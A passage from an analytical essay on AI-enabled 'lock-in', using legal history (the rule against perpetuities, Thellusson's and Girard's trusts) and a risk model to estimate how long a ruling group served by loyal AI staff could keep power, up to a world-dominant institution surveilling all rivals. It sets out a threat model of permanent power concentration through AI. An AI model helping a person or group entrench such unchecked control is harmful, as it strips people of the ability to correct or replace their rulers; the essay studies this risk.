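The copy might also change its mind after thinking about the founder's principles. To prevent this, an institution could forbid certain kinds of reasoning, and in the extreme case halt philosophy or even technological progress. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, stability is easiest for a society willing to stagnate. Such a society would be safe only if none of its neighbours kept developing new technology.

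### How the law limits the dead

Courts have long dealt with people who want to control property after death. The English rule against perpetuities, which dates from a 1682 case, voids a gift if its final owner might still be uncertain more than 21 years after the death of everyone relevant who was alive when the gift was made. In practice, the rule lets a family tie up its property for about a century.

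Peter Thellusson, a London merchant who died in 1797, came close to the limit. He told his trustees to reinvest the income from most of his fortune until every son, grandson and great-grandson alive at his death had died. Some people feared the fund would grow large enough to threaten the state, and in 1800 Parliament banned such long accumulations. The courts upheld Thellusson's will, but legal costs and poor management used up so much of the fund that his heirs received little more than its original value in the late 1850s.

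Charitable trusts can last for ever, but courts can alter their terms when circumstances change. Stephen Girard, a banker who died in 1831, left Philadelphia money for a boarding school for poor white orphan boys. After years of lawsuits and protests, the school admitted black boys in 1968, and it began admitting girls in 1984. An AI trustee that followed only Girard's instructions would have kept rejecting both groups.

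Several American states, including South Dakota in 1983, have weakened or abolished the rule against perpetuities, so a family trust there can now run indefinitely. AI trustees would spare it the neglect and quarrels that Thellusson's fund suffered, but the government could still end it. In 1547 Edward VI's government confiscated the endowments of the chantries, whose priests were meant to pray for their founders' souls for ever. If a dead ruler's executors also commanded the army, they would be much harder to overrule than a trustee, because a court would have no one to send against them.

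### Heirs who need no ability

Blaise Pascal defended hereditary monarchy in the seventeenth century by arguing that a fool who inherits does less harm than a civil war over who is ablest. A good test of this argument is Charles II of Spain, who became king in 1665 at age three. He was ill all his life, but nobody deposed him during his 35-year reign. After he died childless in 1700, European powers fought for more than a decade over who should succeed him.

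Charles needed ministers, and some of them governed in his place. If AI staff did that work, heirs would probably decline faster than Spain's kings did, since no minister could push a hopeless one aside and no war would force the family to find a better one. Their failings would matter less from day to day, but they would still matter in decisions that only the controller can make, such as whether to start a war, whom to name as heir and whether to change the staff's instructions. An heir with full authority over the AI could also quickly give away power that his family had held for 300 years.

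A founder could withhold that authority, but then nobody could correct his mistakes after he died. His heirs would hardly matter, and the institution would keep following his instructions.

### Adding up the risks

Some invented figures illustrate the combined effect the first and fourth premises could have. Suppose a ruling group has a 3% chance each year of losing power through desertion, 1% through a failed succession, 0.5% through revolt and 0.5% through foreign defeat. If the risks are constant and independent, they add up to *r* = 5% a year. The group then lasts 1/*r* years on average, and its chance of lasting *t* years is e^(−*rt*).

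| Risks removed | Total yearly risk | Average time in power | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 20 years | 0.7% | Practically none |
| Succession | 4% | 25 years | 1.8% | Practically none |
| Desertion | 2% | 50 years | 14% | 0.005% |
| Desertion and succession | 1% | 100 years | 37% | 0.7% |

Removing succession alone adds only five years to a ruler's time in power, because desertion usually ends it first. Once desertion has been removed, removing succession adds 50 years. Sandberg's estimate is based on rulers with human staff, so even if accurate, it would be little help in estimating how long an ageless ruler with loyal machines could last.

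With both risks gone, the group lasts five times as long but still has less than a 1% chance of reaching 500 years. To have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, it would need a yearly risk of ln 2 / 1,000, or about 0.07%, so revolt and foreign defeat together would have to become 14 times rarer.

If the risk of losing power stays constant, however small it is, the group will eventually lose power, because its chance of keeping it, e^(−*rt*), shrinks towards zero. Closing some routes to power therefore delays turnover but doesn't end it. The group could last for ever only if the risk kept falling fast enough. If the risk started at 1% a year and halved every century, the total future risk would be 0.01 × 100 / ln 2, or about 1.44, and the chance of never losing power would be e^(−1.44), or 24%. A group might achieve this by using each century of safety to make the next one safer.

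The starting figures suit a personal dictatorship better than a closed aristocracy. If the Venetian nobles had faced a 5% risk of losing power each year, their chance of keeping it for 500 years would have been about one in 70 billion. Their yearly risk was therefore probably far lower, even with human staff.

The results also change if the risks affect one another. OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022) describes how the deaths of European monarchs led to civil and international wars. If half of the risk of revolt and foreign defeat came from successions, solving succession would remove that half too. The total risk would fall to 0.5% a year and the average would double to 200 years. Ending desertion would also make revolts less likely to succeed, because many have depended on soldiers refusing to fire.

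Rulers who no longer feared their staff could also become careless. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz observe that long-serving personal rulers surround themselves with flatterers, lose touch with the public and make mistakes that provoke protests. If carelessness doubled the risks of revolt and foreign defeat, the average time before one of these ended their rule would drop from 100 years to 50.

AI staff would also add a new risk, because if the same AI ran the army and the tax office and carried out the founder's will, an intruder who corrupted it could take control of all three at once. A mutiny is easier to contain because it usually begins in one regiment, and the ruler can send another against it. If corruption of the AI added a 0.5% yearly chance of losing power, the average time in power would fall from 100 years to 67.

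Even if all four premises were true, a regime could still lose power through foreign defeat. Caplan therefore named world government as the great political danger, since it would leave no foreign enemy to defeat a totalitarian regime and no freer country for its future leaders to envy. *AGI and Lock-in* likewise limits its claim about millions of years to an institution that already dominates the world economically and militarily. Such an institution could watch everyone closely enough to stop them building rival armies or weapons of mass destruction. It could also keep copies of its AI in so many places that only a worldwide disaster could destroy them all. The main remaining outside threat would be an alien civilisation.
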